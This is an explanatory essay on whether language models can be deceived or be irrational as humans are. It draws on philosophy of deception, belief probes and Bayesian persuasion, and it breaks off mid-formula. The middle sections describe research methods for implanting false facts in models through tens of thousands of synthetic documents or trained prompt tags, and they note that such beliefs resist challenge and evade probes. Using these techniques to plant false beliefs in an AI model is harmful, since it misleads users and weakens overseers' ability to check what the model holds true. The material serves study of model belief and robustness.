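# Whether AI systems can be deceived as humans are, and whether human-like cognition brings irrationality

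## The question and the background it needs

People believe lies, and they make predictable mistakes of judgement even when nobody lies to them. Do artificial intelligence (AI) systems have the same two weaknesses, and would thinking like a person cause them? Philosophy, psychology, economics and computer science are all relevant. Most of the evidence so far comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

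A well-known human case is the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" and do not notice that the Ark was Noah's (*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, 2025). They often do this even when they know the story. In April 2025, users found that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers at the top of its search results, would explain proverbs that did not exist. Users could get such an explanation by searching for any made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning" (Brian Barrett in *Wired*, cited in Zwicky's *Hallucinated proverbs*, 2025). AI Overviews explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody can trick a person a second time after tricking them once (Engadget, *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*).

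Both questions contain a false presupposition, which is a false claim that a sentence takes for granted without asserting. One presupposes that Moses had an ark, and the other that the proverb exists. Some false presuppositions matter more than these. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) give the example of a user who asks how far from a 5G tower to live to avoid the radiation. The badger example is old by the standards of the field, but the problem remains. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models when it asked them about fake content and false claims circulating online.

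Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief. Misleading is broader, since it means causing a false belief or a wrong answer, whether intentionally or not. The badger question certainly misled Google's program, but calling this deception would assume that the program holds beliefs.

### The argument from human-likeness

It is tempting to infer that the program fails as people fail because it works as people work. Spelled out, the argument runs:

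1. A system with human-like cognition relies on the processes that humans rely on: trust in what others say, mental shortcuts, and attention to what the group thinks.
2. Those processes make humans deceivable.
3. Those processes make humans irrational.

So a system with human-like cognition would be both deceivable and irrational.

The premises are plausible at first sight. Hardly anybody has checked their own date of birth or the existence of Antarctica. People take these things on trust, and liars exploit that trust. But premises 2 and 3 are about humans, while the conclusion is about AI systems, so the argument also assumes that the same processes have the same effects in both. They might not, since a shortcut that misleads a hurried person with a short memory might do no harm in a system that has time to check its work. Being deceived and being irrational can also occur separately. A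 forger can deceive a bank clerk who reasons perfectly well, and a gambler can wrongly believe that red is due at roulette without anyone deceiving him.

Even if every premise of the argument is true and all human-like systems are gullible and irrational, a machine that does not think like a human may still be gullible or irrational for other reasons. Many people hope that such a machine would be free of both faults, but the argument does not support this.

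### Turing on machines that make mistakes

The idea that machines cannot err is about as old as the computer, and the mathematician Alan Turing argued against it early. Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, addressed the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing. He considered an objection based on a proof that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine built for the task must therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a human mathematician, the objection goes, would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach an answer eventually.

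Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its builders could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not limit how much intelligence a machine may show if it isn't expected to be infallible.

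Turing's remark is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. It concerns problems for which no method is sure to work, and it leaves open whether an intelligent machine would make *human* mistakes. In the same lecture, he described machines as taking instructions literally, "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", which gives little reason to expect that an inhuman machine would be hard to fool. He also thought that a machine would need contact with people so that it could "adapt itself to their standards". He had games of chess in mind, but language models have had far more contact with people than that.

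Three years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) took up the claim that "machines cannot make mistakes" and traced it to a confusion between two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. "Errors of conclusion" arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, as when the machine types a false sentence. An abstract machine, the kind mathematicians reason about, cannot by definition commit an error of functioning, but it can commit an error of conclusion. Turing's examples were a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" and, less perversely, one that generalises from observed cases, a method he expected "to lead occasionally to erroneous results." He had already given a human example of this method going wrong, that of English children who decide that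 everybody speaks English.

The badger answer was an error of conclusion. No circuit had to fail for the program to print a false sentence, so better circuits would not have prevented it. A language model is also a machine that generalises from observed cases.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

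Tokens explain some failures that look like stupidity. Models long had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, points out that a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The paper says this is more like a limit of perception than a limit of thought.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human text. For each token in the text, the training program computes a penalty:

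penalty = −log P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. A false sentence that many people write counts as much as a true one, because the model is trained to predict what people wrote.

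Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers to instructions. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. For tasks with checkable results, such as sums or computer programs, they reward the model for correct results. Human weaknesses could therefore come from errors in the human text it was trained on, or from raters who prefer answers that agree with them.

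After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, but the prompt, the text it receives before it answers, varies. A prompt can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and documents or search results fetched by other software. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, stresses the fetched material because false premises may come from a search or another program instead of from "a user entitled to stipulate them".

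A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The chain gives it a chance to recall Noah before it answers "two", but this helps less than one might expect. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models available around the end of 2025 still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false presuppositions.

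### Three senses of "human-like"

A system can be human-like in its behaviour, giving the same answers and making the same mistakes as people. It can be human-like in its internal process, reaching its answers the way people do. Or it can have a human-like learning history, having learned the way people do or from what people have produced. A system may have any of these without the others, and people arguing about gullible machines often switch between them.

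Behaviour is the easiest to check. *Deflating Deflationism* notes that early or smaller language models, like people, often answered "Two" to the Moses question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) borrow the psychologists' term "semantic illusion" for a model's confident error when the model can get the same question right in an equivalent wording, or under a different instruction or setting that adds no information. This definition can be applied using only the model's outputs, and it does not imply that the model and the person make the error through the same mechanism. Kim and colleagues in fact describe the mechanisms of language models as fundamentally different from those of human cognition.

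Matching answers are weaker evidence of a shared process than they seem, judging by *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). In its experiments, four models first gave moral ratings close to those of humans on 30 scenarios, which reproduced an earlier result. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario. People adjusted their ratings to the new meaning, for example judging it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, and the correlation between people and models dropped. The paper concludes that models generalise by similarity of text, while people generalise by similarity of meaning. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. The test is still a good one, because two systems that agree on familiar questions for different reasons will tend to give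 different answers when the questions are altered.

A mismatch does not settle the matter either. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. Humans may be less prone to this slip, but *Deflating Deflationism* says it is arguably another case of the Moses illusion, in which a familiar-sounding question calls up a learned answer too fast. On this view, an isolated failure does not prove that a model cannot reason, just as the Moses illusion does not prove that people cannot. Both may have an ability that fails to show on a given occasion.

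A count of wrong answers is not enough to show what process produced them. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* reports more detailed evidence for humans. People's confidence falls on these trick questions even when the experiment gives them little chance to deliberate, and both the errors and the fall in confidence tend to depend on how close in meaning the wrong word is to the right one. People seem to register the mismatch at some level even when they answer wrongly. To claim that a model shares this process, one would want similar evidence from the model, beyond the same wrong answer.

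Learning history can produce the behaviour without the process. A model might answer "two" because its training text is full of Ark questions with that answer. A later model might answer correctly because its training text is also full of articles about the Moses illusion. We would learn little from either answer about how the model handles a trick question that nobody has written down before. The numbered argument depends on similarity of *process*, but most experiments measure behaviour. Their results are often explained by saying that models pick up human weaknesses from human text, which is a claim about learning history.

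### What "irrational" means

To call anyone irrational, one needs a standard. Two standards from probability theory and economics do most of the work in this field.

Bayesian updating is a norm for belief. It represents a belief as a credence, a number between 0 and 1, and says how credence in a hypothesis H should change when evidence E comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a traveller has a credence of 0.2 that her last train has left. A porter tells her that it has. In her experience, porters say this nine times in ten when it is true and one time in ten when it is false. Her new credence should be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

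Expected utility is a norm for choice. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how much she values it) by her credence that the outcome will follow, and adds up the products. She should take the action with the largest sum. Say that catching the train is worth 100 to the traveller, finding an empty platform 0, and taking a taxi 60. Before the porter spoke, walking to the platform had an expected utility of 80 and beat the taxi. Now it has about 31, and she should take the taxi. (A porter in league with the taxi driver could have brought about the same choice.)

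Both norms require coherence, meaning that her beliefs and choices must be consistent with one another. For instance, she may not prefer the taxi under one description and the train under another when both descriptions present the same options. Neither norm specifies what she should value or what credence she should start from.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared people's judgments with norms of this kind in research that became known through their 1974 article on heuristics and biases. They claimed that people judging uncertain matters seldom calculate and instead use a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. People judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype or how easily examples come to mind, or they start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. These shortcuts produce cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a norm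 of rationality. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which violates the laws of probability.

Systematic errors lean the same way each time, so they don't cancel out over many judgements as random errors tend to. Somebody who knows which way they lean can exploit them, so the same shortcut can be relevant to both premise 2 and premise 3. Tversky and Kahneman thought the shortcuts were useful on the whole, and the programme never held that people cannot reason. Researchers still dispute whether it is irrational for an agent short of time and memory to use them.

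## What being deceived requires, and whether a language model meets it

Some of the people who typed made-up proverbs into Google intended to deceive it. Whether they succeeded depends on whether this kind of program can believe anything.

### The definition of deception

The philosopher James Edwin Mahon reviews the attempts to define deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", covers too much. It would make a deceiver of a white object that looks red in a certain light, and of a speaker who honestly passes on her own mistake. Many philosophers therefore require an intention. The traditional definition, as Mahon gives it, also has a condition about what the deceiver believes:

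*A deceives B if A intentionally causes B to have a false belief, and A knows or believes that it is false.*

A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In one of Mahon's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night.

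Philosophers disagree about several further points:

- Must A think the claim false? Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is in fact dangerous. Some would say that he deceives her.
- Must the belief be new? A might only keep B in a false belief that B would otherwise have given up.
- Must A work through evidence? Suppose Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on Ben's brain. On some accounts this is not deception. If Andrew instead writes a book that claims to prove that the vampires exist, and the book convinces Ben, then Andrew has deceived him.
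- Is it enough that B fails to learn something true, say because A hid part of the newspaper? Mahon reports the objection that ignorance is a different state from error.

All these versions refer to B's beliefs, but none requires B to be human. Mahon notes that the traditional definition of deception applies to anything capable of having beliefs, possibly including dogs and infants. The traditional definition of lying is narrower because it requires the speaker to address someone she takes to be a person. She therefore cannot lie to what she believes is a mere robot, but she could still deceive it if it has beliefs.

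### Three views on whether a language model has beliefs

One answer, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has beliefs in the only sense that matters if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. We do this with a chess program when we say it thinks its queen is in danger. Philosophers call such views interpretationist.

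An interpretationist can say that somebody has deceived a model when we predict its behaviour better by assuming that it believes the falsehood than by assuming that it is humouring the speaker. But the false belief may belong to a character the model is playing. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people playing a game in which Roberta is a queen and Callum is a bard. Predicting what Callum will say next requires attributing mental states to the queen and the bard, who do not exist. If a user persuades a chatbot playing the queen that her bard has betrayed her, the queen has a false belief, but it does not follow that the chatbot has one when the game is over.

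Another approach is to examine what happens inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. An economist can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks is true, but a model cannot collect the dollar. However, researchers can inspect and alter everything that happens inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write.

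The usual instrument is a probe. This is a small separate program that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as text passes through it, and classifies the sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling what a probe finds belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
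- *Coherence*: the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, its negation should read as false, and a rewording should change nothing.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation. One can check this by altering the activations and seeing whether its answers get worse.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had tested some earlier probes that were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein say it is an open question whether any model meets all four requirements.

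On this view, deceiving a model means deliberately giving it evidence that leads it to mark a false sentence as true and to rely on that mark. Developers are very well placed to do this. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that people who control a model's training data and prompts can act as a Cartesian demon, the being in Descartes' thought experiment who deceives a thinker about everything.

The sceptical view is that models have no beliefs in the literal sense. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true self beneath the character it plays. A person might say something false because she believes it, because she wants to deceive, or because she is prone to making things up. They argue that only the last applies directly to a chatbot. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina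 won the 2022 football World Cup, and which says that France are the champions. On their account, what looks like an honest mistake is the model playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, when France won.

Shanahan and colleagues' best evidence is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and has it reveal the answer. The user then has the software generate that last reply again. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, so it cannot have settled on one at the start. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a liar cannot literally deceive a chatbot, and can at most get it to play someone who has been deceived.

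Herrmann and Levinstein reply to Shanahan's earlier argument that a model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. They say the argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth at least some of the time. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address twenty questions, which is an observation about behaviour and needs a different answer. The game tests whether a model has settled on a secret, and a model can fail that test yet give the same answer about the capital of France however often one regenerates it. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that a hidden monologue in which the agent writes down its object would remove the problem, and reasoning models now produce something similar. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later paper by Shanahan, allows that literal talk of belief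 becomes more legitimate as chatbots become able to consult the outside world.

### Five cases that look alike

Suppose a chatbot says that cakes bake at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F. There are at least five things that might lie behind the answer:

- The chatbot believes it.
- The chatbot has conceded, meaning that it gave up its own answer for the one that a user insisted on, whether or not any belief changed.
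- It is playing along with a fiction, for instance as the cook in somebody's story.
- It invented the number because it had nothing better to offer.
- Somebody trained it on false documents about baking.

Training on false documents is a cause, while the other four are conditions the chatbot may be in, so the training could in principle produce any of them or have no effect. The difference between the conditions matters in practice because a user can reverse a concession by withdrawing the pressure and end a fiction by asking the chatbot to stop, but neither step will remove a false belief.

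Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use three measures of how deeply a model believes something: whether the claim spreads to related matters, whether it survives scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements. The first two, together with the question of what the model does when nobody has raised the subject, give a workable test. These are the results one would expect:

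| Why the model says 450°F | Related questions | Challenge | Writing code for an oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes it | Answers fit 450°F | Keeps to 450°F | Sets 450°F |
| It conceded | Answers mostly fit 350°F | Goes back to 350°F once the user stops insisting | Sets 350°F |
| It is playing along | Answers fit 450°F within the story | Drops 450°F when asked to leave the story | Sets 450°F within the story |
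| It invented the number | Answers vary between runs | Drops it or produces another number | Varies between runs |

A chatbot that is pretending well will act on the fiction and reason from it, so only a challenge can reveal the pretence. But a challenge can also mislead the experimenter, because some models abandon true claims as readily as false ones under pressure, so the experimenter should challenge both in the same way. It also matters whether the experimenter asks in the same conversation or a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish changes that training makes to a model's parameters from temporary changes that a prompt makes within a single conversation. A model that accepts a lie in one conversation and shows no trace of it in a new one may still have believed it during the first.

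### Playing a part

The difference between pretending and believing shows up in experiments. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, some of them real people, such as Darwin, and others types from a period. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They presented such a statement as something the model had said, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the statement, and used probes to test whether its representation in the model's activations had moved towards those of true statements. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

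After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, said that it was the character 98 per cent of the time. It had learned to play the character, but it defended the character's false statements in only 14 per cent of challenges, and the probe readings rose by just 0.05. A more thorough method trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook, then on the model's own descriptions of itself as that character. This method raised the rate of defence to 62 per cent and the readings by 0.12.

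Emergent misalignment, rather than role-play, produced the largest internal change. It occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. These models defended false statements 56 per cent of the time when challenged, and their readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The thoroughly trained characters defended false statements at least as often, but their internal readings changed less than half as much. Defending a statement when challenged is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of belief.

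### Implanting a false fact by training

Slocum and colleagues studied whether researchers can make a model believe something false, not merely repeat it. They chose 24 false facts in four groups. Some were *egregious*, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Some were *subtle*, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two groups were invented news, one dated before the end of the model's training data and one dated after.

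For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents set in a world where the fact is true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in the prompt, using whichever of 20 persuasive versions worked best, and directly editing the parameters that seem to store the fact.

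The researchers tested how far the false cake fact carried over to related tasks by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one. Editing the parameters mostly failed to make the model apply the false fact. The prompt and the documents both succeeded, except that egregious falsehoods seldom carried over into practical tasks.

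The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the false fact. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it, while those that had learned it from documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Extra thinking did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens while encouraging it to look for contradictions. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

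Egregiously false claims were harder to implant. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. This is a failure of coherence in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, and it is hard to say which of the two laws such a model believes.

The evidence from inside the models is mixed. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. It did the same for the prompted models, even though those were the ones that gave way when challenged. The researchers then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, training probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one dated after the end of the model's training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

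Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In one version, the notice also listed the false parts. The notices weakened belief in the egregious facts but made little or no difference to belief in the others. When asked directly, the models identified the documents as untrustworthy, but this did not prevent training on them from instilling false beliefs. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none also made little difference.

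An instruction to *pretend* that the facts were true did protect the models. The researchers trained them on conversations that opened with this instruction, and when they later removed it, the models showed no sign of believing the facts. The researchers think the training changed how the models play a role but not their ordinary answers.

Whether training on false documents counts as deceiving a model depends on the disputed condition about evidence. A reader who believes a book despite a notice on every page that it is false has not weighed the evidence. That looks more like Andrew operating on Ben's brain than like Andrew writing a book. However, the training worked better when the documents were consistent with one another and their claims were plausible rather than absurd, much as it would with a human reader. The training produces something close to a false belief, but probably not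 by persuasion.

### Implanting a false fact by prompt

Most people who might want to deceive a model cannot train it and can only give it text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce one model that believes whatever false fact appears in a marked place in its prompt. Prompting alone did not work, so they first trained the model to do this.

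The researchers generated about ten thousand false facts and several hundred documents for each. Each training example put one fact in a tag labelled "facts", followed by a document that took the fact for granted. This trained the model, Qwen3-8B, to predict text that treats the tag's contents as true. Some examples used true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. The researchers then put new false facts in the tag. Their main measure, the belief rate, was the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it.

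On simple questions, the untrained model's belief rate was 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. When the tag contained "Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates", the trained model calculated the company's age from 1995 and wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the date.

In another test, a user asked about the fact and then twice told the model that reliable sources said otherwise. The untrained model asserted the fact and stuck to it in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. When Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of training that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, the figure rose to 55 per cent. Even so, models that had learned a single fact from thousands of documents stuck to it more often.

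Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. They counted how many of the top ten words were "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or similar, in English or Chinese. The untrained model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false fact in the tag, against 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one. As far as this method can detect, the trained model no longer represented the false fact as false.

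Part of the effect may be a general loss of suspicion. After training, false statements in the prompt but outside the tag also produced far fewer of these words. When Sutradhar and Roger asked about invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, the untrained model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real, while the model trained with the tag gave 0.12. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave 0.34, so learning one falsehood had made them more likely to accept others.

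The belief rate is limited evidence that the model believes the facts. The extra stage of training rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures, and a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without coming to believe what is in it. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on claims from two public datasets. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90 per cent of the time after training, but most of those answers included the source of the facts. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes facts about its own situation, such as whether its surroundings are real or simulated, because they measured only behaviour for those facts.

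Their measure may also miss some beliefs, because it counts an answer as a failure if the model says that the fact came from the prompt. A person can name a source and still believe it, as a traveller who says "the porter told me the train has left" may well believe the porter. For an event after the end of the training data, the prompt is also the only source a model has.

### What the sceptic can still say

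Shanahan's account fits these experiments better than one might expect. Training on forty thousand documents that say cakes bake at 450°F changes what text the model predicts. The model might then play an assistant from a world where that is true, just as the older model played one from 2018. Such an assistant would write the oven code, estimate the maintenance budget and argue with anyone who disagreed. If the model never drops the role, none of these tests can show whether it believes the claim or is playing a character who does.

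The sceptic can also question the probes. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that theirs may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes was responding partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how ordinary a text seemed. The same problem also weakens evidence that a model disbelieves implanted facts, since a probe could separate them from real ones on such grounds whether or not the model believes them.

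The experiment with pretending is harder to reconcile with the sceptic's view. Training a model on conversations that asserted a false claim changed what it said in ordinary use, while training it on conversations that presented the claim as pretence did not. If everything a model does is role-play in the same sense, this difference needs an explanation. The sceptic can reply that a model has one default role and many occasional ones, and that the pretending affected only an occasional one. But a default role that guides action, resists argument and stays separate from pretence functions much as belief does in a person, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether to call it belief.

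When a claim contradicts what a model has learned, the experimental results depend on whether the claim is introduced in training or in a prompt. Training on documents that assert a plausible falsehood can make a model pass most of the tests we would use to decide whether a person believed it. An ordinary model given a false statement in its prompt usually goes along with it, but stops when challenged. A challenge will not show whether a model believed a claim it has learned nothing about, because it has no answer of its own to return to. For example, a user might say that her train has been cancelled, and the model might plan her evening around that.

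## Why a perfectly rational agent can still be deceived

A stranger tells a woman that her train has been cancelled, and she has only his word to go on. If he is lying and she goes home, he has deceived her, but she may still have reasoned well, giving his word exactly the weight it deserved.

### One lie and many lies

Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and that a listener will hear about it from one of two kinds of speaker. Nine speakers in ten are honest and assert the claim only if it is true. The rest always assert it. The listener knows these proportions but cannot tell which kind of speaker she has met. If the speaker asserts the claim, her credence should be:

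P(true | asserted) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71

In 100 such meetings, the claim is true 20 times, and the speaker asserts it each time. It is false 80 times, and in 8 of those the speaker is dishonest and asserts it anyway. So she hears 28 assertions, of which 8 (about 29 per cent) are false. If she acts on every assertion, she will be wrong 8 times, and better reasoning from the same evidence would not have prevented this. If she always treated the claim as false, she would be wrong 20 times, so she does better to listen, even though listening lets dishonest speakers deceive her.

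Now suppose that half of all speakers are dishonest, and she doesn't know it. The 20 true claims still produce 20 assertions, but the 80 false ones now produce 40, so only a third of the claims she hears are true. Her credence in each is still 0.71, and if she acts on it she will be wrong 40 times in 100, twice as often as if she had listened to nobody.

Liars will sometimes fool a listener who assumes that nine in ten speakers are honest, but her credence is right on average if that assumption is true. If only half are honest, liars will fool her systematically. This doesn't prove that she is irrational, since her estimate may come from years among honest people in another town. She would be irrational if she kept it after seeing plenty of evidence against it.

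### Persuading a judge who knows the design

A speaker can also steer a rational listener without ever saying anything false. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits.

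The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed it. His best design gives these probabilities:

| Defendant | Result "innocent" | Result "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent | 4/7 | 3/7 |

Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees a "guilty" result, she puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or 0.5. This makes her indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could let slightly fewer innocent people test "guilty" and get almost as many convictions.) She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

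She has not broken any rule of probability. Her credence is 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 40 per cent, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals her prior. This is true of any evidence a Bayesian might receive, because the probabilities of guilt after each result, weighted by how often each result occurs, must add up to the overall probability of guilt. The prosecutor cannot raise her average credence, but he can choose how her credence varies around that average. She would acquit at 0.3 anyway, so he loses nothing when her credence falls to 0, but raising it to 0.5 changes the verdict.

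The same equality limits how often the prosecutor can get a conviction. If the judge convicts with probability q, and only when her credence in guilt is at least 0.5, then 0.5 × q cannot exceed her prior of 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. If she required a credence of 0.9, she would convict at most a third of the time.

The judge is also right as often as she would be without the evidence. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the evidence, she is right in all 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions, also 70 in total. But a fully informative investigation would have made her right in all 100 cases, with only 30 convictions.

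It would be odd to say that the prosecutor deceives the judge, because her credence of 0.5 is correct for her evidence and she knows what he is doing. He influences her by choosing what she learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply their result to lobbying groups, which do the same when they choose which studies to fund. The prosecutor also depends on the rule against lying. If he could report whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, the judge would ignore him, and he would get no convictions.

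### Listening to someone with other interests

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that nobody can check. The basic result comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how good a company is, and the receiver acts on what the sender tells her. In every equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the other does, the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

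Suppose, for example, that a company's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An investor wants to invest an amount equal to that quality, while an analyst wants her to invest 10 more. Each has a loss equal to the square of the difference between the amount invested and the amount they want. If she took his figures literally, he would add 10 to every one. The most informative thing he can credibly tell her is whether the quality is above or below 30. She invests 65 if he says "above" and 15 if he says "below", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the quality is exactly 30, he wants her to invest 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to move the boundary.

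Suppose the quality is 35. The analyst wants an investment of 45, so he truthfully says "above", and she invests 65, which is 30 too much for her. If he had falsely said "below", she would have invested 15, which is only 20 too little. His true answer leads her to a worse investment than the false one would whenever the quality is between 30 and 40, or one time in ten. She knows this, but she can prevent it only by ignoring him. She would then invest 50 every time, and her root-mean-square error would rise from about 18 points to about 29.

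Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, supplies the vocabulary for such cases by separating three things that a message can be:

- It is a *lie* if its accepted meaning is false given what the sender knows.
- It is *deceptive* if another message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth.
- It is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

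To define "closer to the truth", Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs after message m with those she would have had after another message n, which must leave the truth some probability. Message m is deceptive if

beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × ρ

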